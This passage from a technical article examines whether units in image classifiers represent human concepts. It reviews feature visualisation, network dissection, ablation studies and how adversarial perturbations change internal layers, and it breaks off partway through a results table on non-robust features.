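- The weights leading into the units look suited to detecting curves, and later units that need curves, such as circle detectors, use their output.
- Artificial units with weights set by hand to detect curves behave much like the learned ones.

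A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, also examined weak activations, which the strongest examples leave out. Edges and angles activated the units weakly, as expected of a curve detector, and any unrelated second function would have to be rare. This is good evidence that some units represent a human concept, but a curve is much simpler than a wheel or a dog face.

The evidence is weaker for most units. Freiesleben objects that a feature visualisation varies with the starting noise and the exact goal of the search. Three runs on one unit produced pictures in which people might see cat heads, car fronts and bees' bodies. People also tend to look for familiar things and may overlook a texture that has more effect on the unit.

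*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that feature visualisations can be completely misleading. The researchers built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualisation shows a doughnut. A small added classifier distinguishes photographs from synthetic pictures, and passes on a feather unit's activation for photographs and a doughnut unit's activation for synthetic pictures. When the researchers altered every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer in this way, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

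Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain such a trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. They compared each layer's response to photographs of a class with its response to the feature visualisation for that class. They scaled similarity so that 1 is typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 is typical of photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0. In those layers, the network therefore processes a photograph of a cat differently from the visualisation that strongly excites its "cat" output.

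Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the inputs with the highest and lowest activations are generally not enough to predict a unit's response to other inputs. This is true even when the unit is just a weighted sum of several pixels. The sum is highest when every pixel with a positive weight is at its brightest and every pixel with a negative weight is at its darkest, so the maximising input shows the sign of each weight but not its size. They recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses about a unit, but not to confirm them.

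### Scoring units with network dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed a test that uses real images and gives each unit a score. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. The method treats each unit as follows:

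1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's map of activations.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, calculate how well the marked regions match the labelled ones.
5. Name the unit after the best-matching concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

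The score is the *intersection over union*, or IoU. If M is the set of pixels marked by the unit and L is the set labelled with the concept,

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

The numerator is the number of pixels in both sets, and the denominator is the number in at least one. Suppose the unit marks 5,000 pixels, lamps cover 12,000, and 2,000 pixels are in both sets. The union has 5,000 + 12,000 − 2,000 = 15,000 pixels, so the IoU is 2,000/15,000, or about 0.13.

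This unit counts as a lamp detector even though 60% of the region it marks lies outside the lamps. An overlap of about 650 pixels, or 13% of its region, would be enough to pass the 0.04 threshold. That threshold is still far above chance, since a region placed at random would overlap the lamps by about 60 pixels and score 0.0035. Because the method fixes the size of the marked region, the highest possible score in this example is 5,000/12,000, or 0.42, for a unit that marked only lamps.

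Bau and colleagues found that colours and textures dominated the first two layers of AlexNet, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth, as the common picture of the layers predicts. They also asked people whether the names given to units fitted, using units that people had already found interpretable. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's names, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

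Freiesleben finds these results much less impressive than they first appear. Bau and colleagues do not justify the threshold of 0.04, and even the best example in their published gallery scores only 0.293. Freiesleben adds that in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the threshold and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Up to 37 units match the same concept, "airplane".

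The low scores are the weaker part of this criticism. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, and a unit with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied a slightly different version of the method to a network trained to recognise scenes, with training labels that included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane". Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, yet a simple threshold on its activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

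The 37 airplane units are a more serious problem for the claim that single units stand for concepts. They may respond to different views or parts of airplanes, but then only the group as a whole represents "airplane". The many unmatched units are harder to interpret, because a unit that responds to a concept missing from the list of 1,197 will also score badly.

### Are units better than random directions?

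Finding units that match concepts would mean little if arbitrary combinations of units matched them equally well. Szegedy and colleagues therefore compared single units with random combinations of units. For each unit, they found the held-out images that activated it most. They then chose a random direction v and found the images with the largest values of φ(x) · v, the sum of the layer's activations weighted by v.

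The digits that most activated one MNIST unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those with the highest values along one random direction in activation space shared a loop at the lower left. Photographs in AlexNet gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual units.

Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison with their IoU scores. They took the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer and applied a random *rotation*, which replaces the units with 256 new combinations without losing any information. If one unit responded to wheels and another to fur, for example, a rotation might replace their activations with

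0.8 × wheel + 0.6 × fur and −0.6 × wheel + 0.8 × fur.

A later layer could recover both original activations from the two combinations, even though neither combination has a simple name. The number of concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%, but it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as units.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found a similar drop with other training data. They also found a likely reason for the disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues, which is that a few top images can make a direction look more meaningful than it is. The image patches that most strongly activated one rotated direction consistently showed heads, but across the whole image collection that direction matched heads less well than a single unit did.

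The rotation test shows that units match named concepts better than random directions do. It does not compare units with directions chosen to fit a concept, which might match better.

The match between units and concepts also appears unnecessary for accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the last layers of a network, it reached 51.9% accuracy with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of concept detectors but slightly increased accuracy.

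### What happens when researchers remove units

The evidence so far concerns coactivation. To test what a unit contributes, researchers set its output to zero and measure what the network can no longer do. Early results suggested that the most interpretable units were not especially important. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) review two such studies in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. In one, units that responded mainly to one class mattered no more to overall accuracy than other units. In the other, removing a language network's "sentiment neuron" barely affected how well it detected sentiment. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, also found that interpretable units were not critical to performance on new data.

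However, removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a bed unit from a version of AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also made the network worse at recognising fountains and hot springs.

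Freiesleben remains unconvinced because the loss for a class was usually much smaller, about 8% on average, and predicts that even removing all 37 airplane units would make little difference. Nobody in these studies tried that exact experiment, but removing groups of units can have large effects. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28% on average, while removing five random units had a negligible effect.

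Bau and colleagues did a similar experiment in 2020 on a layer of 512 units. The table shows the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%, and at choosing the right label out of 365.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

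The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing these four alone reduced the ski resort figure to 64.0%. The network therefore relies mostly on a small group of units to recognise ski resorts. But Bau and colleagues selected the units for their effect on the class and only then checked which concepts they matched. To show that the network uses a unit to represent snow, they would have to remove it and find that the network gets worse at snowy scenes in general but stays about as good at others. The bed and waterfall units come closer to passing this test, because the classes they affected share the concept each unit matched.

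The effects are easier to see in a network that generates pictures. Bau and colleagues removed 20 tree units from a network that produces scenes with churches, and more than half of the tree area disappeared while other objects stayed intact. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added doors to buildings but not to the sky. These groups of units seem to stand for "tree" and "door", although the experiments do not show that any single unit does.

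### Training networks without selective units

Removing a unit tests a network that has already learned to rely on it, but another network might manage without such units altogether. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training. They measured each unit's *class selectivity*:

selectivity = (highest class mean − mean for other classes) / (highest class mean + mean for other classes).

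If a unit's average activation is 6 for bedrooms and 2 for all other classes, its selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity to the quantity that training minimises, choosing its sign to either discourage or encourage selectivity.

Discouraging selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. A network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%, and at 0.12 accuracy was about the same as at the start. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

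Selectivity could have shifted from single units to directions, which are weighted combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective directions and found that these had generally become less selective too. In the last two convolutional layers, however, they remained about as selective as before, so directions there could still separate the classes.

These results count against the idea that networks need units dedicated to single classes, but they are weaker evidence about units for concepts. A wheel unit would respond to cars, bicycles and lorries, so it could have low class selectivity and still represent wheels. Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that the units that best matched concepts tended to be important for many classes.

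More recent work also looks for human concepts in parts of a network other than single neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a "unit" as anything in a network that produces a single number for each input, which includes neurons, directions and the features of sparse autoencoders. Researchers can then test all of them in the same way, without assuming that neurons are special.

Some units meet Freiesleben's coactivation condition reasonably well, at least on ordinary images. The evidence that units play a functional role is strongest for groups of units and for a few single units, such as the bed and waterfall detectors. For most single units, it is unclear whether they play the role of the concept they match.

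## What happens inside the network when the input is perturbed?

The third step of the argument from small perturbations is the claim that tiny perturbations greatly change the responses of layers inside the network. The main evidence comes from Dong and colleagues, who studied three ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They made ten adversarial versions of each of 50,000 validation photographs, targeting the ten classes to which the networks gave the lowest probability. Their search minimised the sum of the perturbation's L2 size and the losses of all three networks, which favours perturbations that transfer between networks. Each network correctly labelled at most 0.32% of the resulting 500,000 images.

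### A "bird head" unit

For each unit, Dong and colleagues compared the 1% of photographs (500 images) and the 1% of adversarial images (5,000 images) that activated it most. Unit 147 in a late layer of VGG-16 appeared to detect bird heads when they looked only at the photographs. Its top adversarial images showed many kinds of objects, most of which VGG-16 mislabelled as birds. Adversarial images that did contain birds did not activate the unit. Other units with a clear theme behaved similarly.

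To check this pattern across many units, the researchers turned each unit's top images into lists of class shares. The list p gives the share of each class among the top photographs. For the top adversarial images, q gives the shares of the classes that the pictures really show, and q̃ the shares of the classes that the attack aimed at. One score compares p with q:

CS₁ = pᵀCq / (√(pᵀCp) · √(qᵀCq)).

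The other score, CS₂, uses the same formula with q̃ in place of q. C is a table of similarities between classes, in which the entry for two classes is exp(−d²/2), where d is the number of steps between them in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. Two kinds of cat that are two steps apart have a similarity of 0.14, while a Persian cat and a wolfhound, four steps apart, have a similarity of 0.0003.

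Suppose a unit's top photographs are 90% birds and 10% trucks, and the two classes have a similarity of 0. Suppose also that its top adversarial images show 20% birds and 80% trucks, but 80% were altered to be classified as birds and 20% as trucks. CS₁, which compares the photographs with what the adversarial images show, is then 0.35. CS₂, which compares the photographs with the classes the attacks targeted, is 0.99. The unit's response therefore follows the network's answer much more closely than what the image shows.

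Dong and colleagues plotted both scores against pᵀCp, which is high when a unit's top photographs come from a few closely related classes. Five volunteers compared 2,000 pairs of units to judge which one consistently represented a higher-level concept, and their choices agreed with pᵀCp 84% to 89% of the time. As pᵀCp increased, CS₁ fell and CS₂ rose, so the units that seemed to detect objects or parts tracked the wrong answer most closely. The researchers concluded that these units respond to patches that help distinguish the classes and do not detect objects.

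Two features of the test make the result look more dramatic. Network dissection found that object detectors are more common in later layers, so the trend may partly reflect a unit's depth rather than the kind of concept it matches. The attacks also pushed perturbed birds away from "bird" and thousands of other pictures towards it, so a perturbed bird could activate the unit fairly strongly and still rank below the top 1%.

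### How far a whole representation moves

Dong and colleagues also measured distances between representations in the last convolutional layer. They calculated two ratios for each adversarial image:

- r₁ is its average distance from photographs of its true class, divided by the average distance among those photographs.
- r₂ is its average distance from photographs of the target class, divided by the average distance between photographs of the true class and the target class.

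If an image's representation had not changed, r₁ and r₂ would typically both be about 1. If the representation had moved away from the true class and towards the target, r₁ would be above 1 and r₂ below 1. The averages over all adversarial images were as follows.

| Network | r₁ (true class) | r₂ (target class) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 |

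In AlexNet, an adversarial image was only 7% farther from photographs of its true class than those photographs were from one another. It is debatable whether that counts as a great change. The movement was larger in the other two networks, and in all three it was towards the target.

The ratios do not show which class an image is closer to, because they have different denominators. For example, if photographs of the same class are 10 units apart on average in VGG-16, the adversarial image is 12.6 units from its true class. If photographs of the two different classes are 14 units apart, the image is 10.2 units from the target class and therefore closer to it. If they are 20 units apart, the image is 14.6 units from the target class and therefore closer to its true class.

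### Late layers have to change

An input perturbation that changes the network's answer must also change φ(x), the activations of the last hidden layer. The network computes its class scores from φ(x). Ignoring constant terms, which do not affect the argument, it chooses class b over class a when (w_b − w_a) · φ(x) is positive, where w_a and w_b are the weights for the two classes. An attack cannot alter the weights, so to change the answer from a to b, it must change φ(x) enough to turn this quantity from negative to positive. This is true whether the layer represents human concepts, textures or nothing that people could name.

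The same reasoning applies to the bird-head unit. If VGG-16 uses this unit as evidence for "bird", a perturbation that makes the network answer "bird" will probably raise the unit's activation. On images perturbed this way, the unit fails Freiesleben's coactivation condition because it is active when no bird is present, but it behaves as we would expect from the functional-role condition.

*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence that attacks work through such units. They applied network dissection to a ResNet-152, using both ordinary and perturbed images. When an attack changed "table lamp" to "studio couch", late units that matched lamps became less active and units that matched sofas became more active. When another attack changed "airliner" to "seashore", airplane units responded less and beach units responded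 more. An early unit for the colour blue responded to both versions, which makes sense because sky and sea are both blue.

Xu and colleagues ranked the units by how much an attack changed the image regions they responded to. The most affected units usually matched human concepts better than randomly chosen units did, and the link was stronger in later layers. In a preliminary test, masking sensitive units made the network somewhat more robust but slightly reduced its accuracy on unperturbed images.

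These results suggest that a late unit in Dong and colleagues' evidence can play the role of "bird head" in the network's computation and still respond to the wrong pictures. People also misapply concepts, as when they mistake a coiled rope for a snake. But a change they could not see would not make them mistake a clearly visible car for a snake, so the network's fault is still serious.

### Following a perturbation through the layers

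Late layers must change, so the earlier ones are more informative. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained a linear probe on each layer of a ResNet-152 adapted to CIFAR-10 to predict which of the ten classes an image belonged to. They then attacked the full classifier with perturbations of up to 8/255 in L∞ norm and ran the probes again.

In most layers, the probes were almost as accurate on the attacked pictures as on the originals. The probability of the attacker's target class rose only in the last layers. When an attack made the network label a dog as a car, the middle layers still mostly represented a dog. A 2024 workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, reports the same finding and concludes that deep networks have more robust internal representations than researchers had thought.

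The probes in these experiments predict class labels rather than concepts such as wheels or ears. A layer can retain enough information to identify a dog even if its supposed ear detector has stopped working. The early probes were also less accurate before the input was perturbed, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

Preliminary tests with concept probes gave similar results. They used a fruit and vegetable classifier built on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text. When an attack changed the classifier's answer for a lemon to "tomato", the output of the "oval" probe in the last layer gradually fell, while that of the "sphere" probe rose. The outputs of the "sphere" probes in the first and middle layers did not change. In an attack from "lemon" to "banana", the outputs of the "yellow" probes stayed the same in all three layers. The tests covered only a few examples and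 were not systematic, and a "sphere" probe trained on fruit may partly detect tomatoes and oranges instead of the shape.

Dharmaretnam, Foster and Fyshe (2021), in *Words as a window*, avoided training probes by using word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which words appear. Suppose an attack changes the network's label for a picture from "cat" to "lorry". They calculated how similar a layer's representation of the attacked picture was to its representations of 100 correctly labelled pictures of other things. They then compared this pattern of similarities with the corresponding patterns for the words "cat" and "lorry". If it correlated better with the pattern for "cat", they counted the layer's representation as closer to the true class.

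In a test of 596 successful attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the representations were usually closer to the true class in early layers and to the attack's target class in later layers. When the two classes were very different, the representations stayed closer to the true class until quite late in the network. When the classes were closely related, the results were near chance in most layers, probably because the classes' word vectors were too similar to separate.

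#### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, but many recent models are *vision transformers*. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In every layer, it updates these lists by combining information from different patches. It also uses an extra list to gather information for classifying the picture.

Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, followed perturbations through the 12 layers of a transformer trained on ImageNet. They made 500 perturbed pictures whose final representations closely matched those of unrelated pictures. They then compared the original and perturbed versions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at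 right angles. They numbered the layers from 0 to 11 and found three stages:

- In layers 0 to 2, the two versions remained very similar. At least 80% of the patch representations had a similarity between 0.8 and 1.
- In layers 3 to 8, they gradually moved apart.
- In layers 9 to 11, their similarity dropped sharply, and the perturbed picture became more similar to the target.

The researchers also looked for units that were among the most important for the perturbed picture but not for the original. Such units were rare in the early layers. They made up 30% to 40% of the most important units in the middle layers, and 60% to 70% in the late layers under the broadest definition of "most important". Their share dropped in the final layer. Scaling down the activations of these units restored many correct answers, which shows that the units contributed to the errors. In one test, accuracy on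 adversarial examples reached 77.8%.

Islam and colleagues argue that the changes behind the wrong answer are already present in the early layers in a hidden form. Some version of this must be true, because each layer gets its information from the layers below it. If a difference grew by half at every layer, for example, it would be about 130 times as large after twelve layers. An early layer can therefore look almost unaffected and still pass on a small difference that later causes an error.

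### Attacks aimed at the layers themselves

A standard attack is designed only to change the network's answer, which may be why it doesn't disturb the middle layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested this by aiming attacks at the probe on one chosen layer. Accuracy at that layer fell to 0%, even when it was an early one. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mostly affected that part of the network and had much less effect on layers far from the target.

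This result weakens the workshop paper's conclusion about robust representations, because the middle layers resist attacks aimed at the output but not attacks aimed at the middle layers themselves. More encouragingly, no single attack disturbed every layer, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan used this finding to build a defence that combines the predictions of several layers.

Other attacks, however, can disturb many layers at once. *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) presents an attack that lowers the stronger activations and raises the weaker ones in every layer. The paper compares it with three versions of projected gradient descent on ImageNet classifiers, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the representations of the original and perturbed pictures in the layer just before the class scores.

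| Goal of the attack | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the loss for the network's original answer | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Raise another class's score above the original's | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Produce the least likely class | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Disrupt every layer | 0.81 | 0.55 |

Attacks with the same perturbation budget can change a network's internal activations by very different amounts. Ganeshan and colleagues tried to reconstruct pictures from the activations in each layer of VGG-16. After a standard attack, the reconstruction closely resembled the one from the original picture. After an attack targeting every layer, reconstructions from the later layers had lost most of their recognisable content.

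#### Copying another picture's representation

An attack can also replace a representation with that of a completely different picture. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started with two photographs, a source and a guide. They looked for a perturbed version of the source, I, that would minimise

‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(guide)‖²

while no pixel changed by more than a fixed limit, usually 10 out of 255. Here φₖ is the representation in layer k. The class labels play no part in the formula. People still see the source photograph, with no visible trace of the guide.

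The main experiments used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. For 100 random pairs of photographs, the network never gave the perturbed picture the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. In the last hidden layer, the perturbation removed about 88% of the original distance between source and guide. The perturbed picture was often closer to the guide than any other real photograph of the guide's class. Earlier layers were harder to control. In the second convolutional layer, perturbations with the same size limit removed only about a third of the distance.

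Sabour and colleagues also compared their method with an ordinary attack on the label. They used intersection over union, the score that network dissection uses, to measure the overlap between the units active for the source and those active for its perturbed version.

| Layer of CaffeNet | Overlap after an attack on the label | Overlap after copying a guide |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 94% | 78% |
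| Third convolutional layer | 85% | 60% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 70% | 33% |
| Last hidden layer | 39% | 12% |

Both attacks affected later layers more than earlier ones, and the attack that copied a guide had the larger effect throughout. Even the ordinary attack had replaced a substantial share of the active units by the fifth layer, so in this network it also affected layers before the end.

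Approximate linearity does not fully explain these results. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source picture, the best perturbations reduced the distance to the guide by at most about 20%, far less than with the real network.

Training does not seem to explain them either. A CaffeNet with random weights, arranged so that they did not duplicate one another, was as easy to manipulate in its last hidden layer as the trained one. With ordinary random weights, the perturbation removed 74% of the distance instead of 88%. As with Montanari and Wu's random networks, this sensitivity alone does not show that training failed to produce human concepts. It does show that different pictures can have similar representations, which is a problem for anyone who reads concepts from the representations alone.

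### Are perturbed images a fair test?

Researchers usually work out what a unit means from ordinary photographs. A perturbed image contains a pattern designed to mislead the network, and such a pattern would almost never arise by chance. Someone defending the name "bird-head unit" could therefore say that it was meant to describe only the unit's response to ordinary photographs.

Dong and colleagues' own data give this objection some support. They estimated the normal range of representations for each class and calculated how typical each image was of the class the network chose. A randomly chosen adversarial image was less typical than a randomly chosen photograph 82% of the time for AlexNet, 85% for VGG-16 and 93% for ResNet-18. So most of the adversarial images produced activations that were unusual for the class the network assigned to them.

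The objection is weaker against the pictures that copy a guide. Sabour and colleagues compared the representations of these pictures with those of real photographs near the guide, using a statistical model of that neighbourhood and a separate test based on the directions to neighbouring points. By both measures, the perturbed pictures looked like ordinary members of the group. This is partly because the attack moves each picture's representation very close to that of a real photograph, but the activations still give no obvious sign that anything is wrong. By contrast, pictures made by ordinary attacks on the label fitted the same kind of model poorly.

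Features learned from ordinary data can also remain informative under attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested this with sparse autoencoders in a CLIP vision transformer. When the autoencoders' reconstructions replaced the model's own activations, the model still mislabelled most attacked images, so the reconstructions preserved most of the attack's effect.

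How far the objection succeeds depends on what the label "bird head" is meant to claim. The label can still describe how a unit behaves on ordinary photographs, despite Dong and colleagues' experiment. But it can't mean that the unit picks out the same images that people would, because people see a slightly perturbed photograph of a bird's head as the same photograph and apply the concept to both.

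### Why the studies seem to disagree

Dong and colleagues conclude that representations are not robust codes for visual concepts, while the workshop paper concludes that they are more robust than expected. Much of this conflict arises because the studies measured different things.

Dong and colleagues measured distances only in the last convolutional layer, whereas the workshop paper's main result concerns layers before the final few. In ResNet-18, little more than an averaging step separates the last convolutional layer from the class scores. AlexNet has two hidden layers in between, and its representations moved less. But VGG-16 also has two, and its r₁ was close to ResNet-18's, so these extra layers don't fully explain the difference.

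The studies also used different measures. Suppose a probe subtracts a layer's second activation from its first, and a perturbation changes the activations from (5, 2, 1) to (5, 2, 6). The representation has moved a distance of 5, but the probe still outputs 3. A layer can change considerably while the information that a particular probe uses stays intact. In Ganeshan and colleagues' reconstructions, for example, recognisable content survived standard attacks that substantially changed late activations.

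The attack's target also affects what happens inside the network. Dong and colleagues targeted the least likely classes, which probably requires moving the representation further than targeting a similar class would. Attacks on a middle layer or on every layer cause damage that standard attacks do not.

The images and networks account for some of the remaining difference. The finding that only the last layers change comes from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of tiny images. Inception-v3, CaffeNet and the vision transformer all showed a more gradual shift on ImageNet. Sabour and colleagues' method also worked less reliably on low-resolution images and handwritten characters. None of these studies varied the dataset, the network and the attack one at a time, so we cannot say how much each contributes.

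Step 3 is therefore too general. Standard attacks change late layers substantially and early layers little, while their effect on middle layers varies between experiments. An attacker who targets a particular layer can usually change it a great deal, although the earliest layers may need larger perturbations. In the argument against human concepts, standard attacks therefore provide little evidence about early detectors for edges and colours, but much stronger evidence about late units and representations that supposedly stand for objects.

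### Training the layers to stay the same

If this sensitivity depends on how engineers train a network, they might be able to reduce it. Dong and colleagues tried to do so with a version of adversarial training that includes a *consistency loss*. For a photograph x with label y and a perturbed version x*, they minimised

α · L(x, y) + (1 − α) · L(x*, y) + β · ‖φ(x) − φ(x*)‖².

The first two terms reward correct answers on the original and perturbed pictures. The third penalises any difference between their representations in the last convolutional layer. α is 0.5 and β is 0.1.

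After retraining, the average r₁ on the 500,000 adversarial images was 0.98 for AlexNet, 0.99 for VGG-16 and 0.98 for ResNet-18, so the images were about as close to their true class as ordinary photographs. The average r₂ rose to 0.90, 0.92 and 0.87, so the images were farther from the target class than before retraining, but still somewhat closer to it than ordinary photographs. CS₁ now stayed high and CS₂ low even for units that matched objects, and a unit's top photographs and top adversarial images showed similar things.

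The improvement was less general than these figures suggest. The 500,000 images were made to fool the original networks, so they were a weaker test of the retrained ones. The last column of the table gives the results of using the fast gradient sign method on the retrained networks, which Dong and colleagues did with a budget of 5 out of 255.

| Network | Accuracy on photographs, before → after retraining | Accuracy on the 500,000 images, before → after | Accuracy of retrained network under the new attack |
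|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 54.53% → 49.89% | 0.32% → 41.37% | 3.84% |
| VGG-16 | 68.20% → 62.81% | 0.32% → 45.7% | 10.17% |
| ResNet-18 | 66.38% → 64.24% | 0.02% → 46.42% | 3.63% |

Retraining lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2 to 5 percentage points. The retrained networks were fairly robust to the old perturbations, but a simple new attack still succeeded most of the time. A unit that responds similarly to photographs and to the old adversarial images may therefore still respond incorrectly under other attacks of the same size.

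In a shorter follow-up paper with the same title, Dong and colleagues made new adversarial images for each network, including the retrained ones. They also used network dissection to count the units that matched an object.

| Network | Standard: photographs | Standard: perturbed | Retrained: photographs | Retrained: perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 11.3% |
| VGG-16 | 34.6% | 6.4% | 30.9% | 17.4% |
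| ResNet-18 | 33.8% | 6.1% | 33.8% | 6.8% |

Retraining helped VGG-16 considerably but barely changed the result for object units in ResNet-18. Texture units in ResNet-18 recovered better, with their share on perturbed images rising from 4.3% to 15.0%. Retraining also reduced ordinary accuracy more this time, by about 6 percentage points for VGG-16 and 11 to 12 for the other two networks.

Training against one kind of change may not help with others. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes transformers retrained on common image corruptions, such as blur, rather than on perturbations chosen to fool them. The retrained models tended to reach the correct answer at an earlier layer than the original model, but this benefit did not extend to other families of corruption.

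Which layers need retraining also seems to depend on the data. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021), ordinary retraining of only the first two blocks of a robust CIFAR-10 network removed its robustness but hardly changed its accuracy on unperturbed pictures. Later blocks mattered more on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result fits the idea that small differences in early layers grow into large ones later. It also means that the layers where probes first detect an error may not be the ones that make the network sensitive to perturbations.

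## Do perturbations exploit real patterns that people do not use?

People recognise a dog in a picture by features such as its ears and tail, but the picture also contains faint patterns in its pixel values, some of which may be common in pictures of dogs and rare elsewhere. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks learn such patterns because they help to predict the label, and that perturbations fool networks by reversing them. If so, a network that changes its answer from "dog" to "frog" is responding to a pattern that does distinguish frogs from dogs in ordinary pictures, although people cannot see it.

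### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A *feature* is any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. How furry an animal looks is a feature in this sense, and so is any weighted sum of pixels. A feature is *useful* if, for some ρ above 0,

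E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

E stands for the average over labelled inputs. The average is high if f is usually positive for class +1 and negative for class −1. A useful feature is *robust* if the average stays above 0 even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every input. That is, for some γ above 0,

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition, but its worst-case average is below 0.

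Suppose +1 means "truck" and −1 means "frog". How boxy the object looks might have an ordinary average of 0.8. If an attacker can lower this by at most 0.3, the worst-case average is 0.5, so boxiness is robust. A faint pixel pattern might have an ordinary average of 0.6. If an attacker can lower this by 1, the worst-case average is −0.4, so the pattern helps on ordinary pictures but points to the wrong class under attack.

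Standard training favours whatever predicts the labels best on ordinary data, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues work out the consequences exactly for inputs that follow a normal distribution in each class. Imagine an input with two measurements. In class +1, the first has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has an average of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01. In class −1, the averages are −1 and −0.03. The sign of the first measurement gives the wrong class 16% of the time, and the sign of the second only 0.1% of the time. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 300. A typical member of class +1 then scores

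1 × 1 + 300 × 0.03 = 10.

Lowering the second measurement by 0.06 changes the score to 1 − 9 = −8, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. Lowering the first by the same amount changes the score by only 0.06. The classifier is right to rely more on the second measurement, which is the better evidence. It fails because a change of 0.06 is large compared with the natural variation in that measurement but tiny by the attacker's measure of distance. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, this vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

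### Training on labels that look wrong

Whether real photographs contain useful, non-robust features is a question for experiment. Ilyas and colleagues designed a training set in which these would be the only helpful features:

1. Train a standard classifier on ordinary images.
2. Choose a new label for each training image.
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the classifier gives it the new label.
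4. Store the perturbed image with the new label.
5. Train a new classifier on the stored images, and test it on unperturbed images with their true labels.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 used an L2 budget of 0.5, equivalent to changing each colour value by about two of its 255 steps. The new labels were drawn at random in one version of the training set, while the other version replaced each class with the next one on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". The experiments also used Restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

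| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
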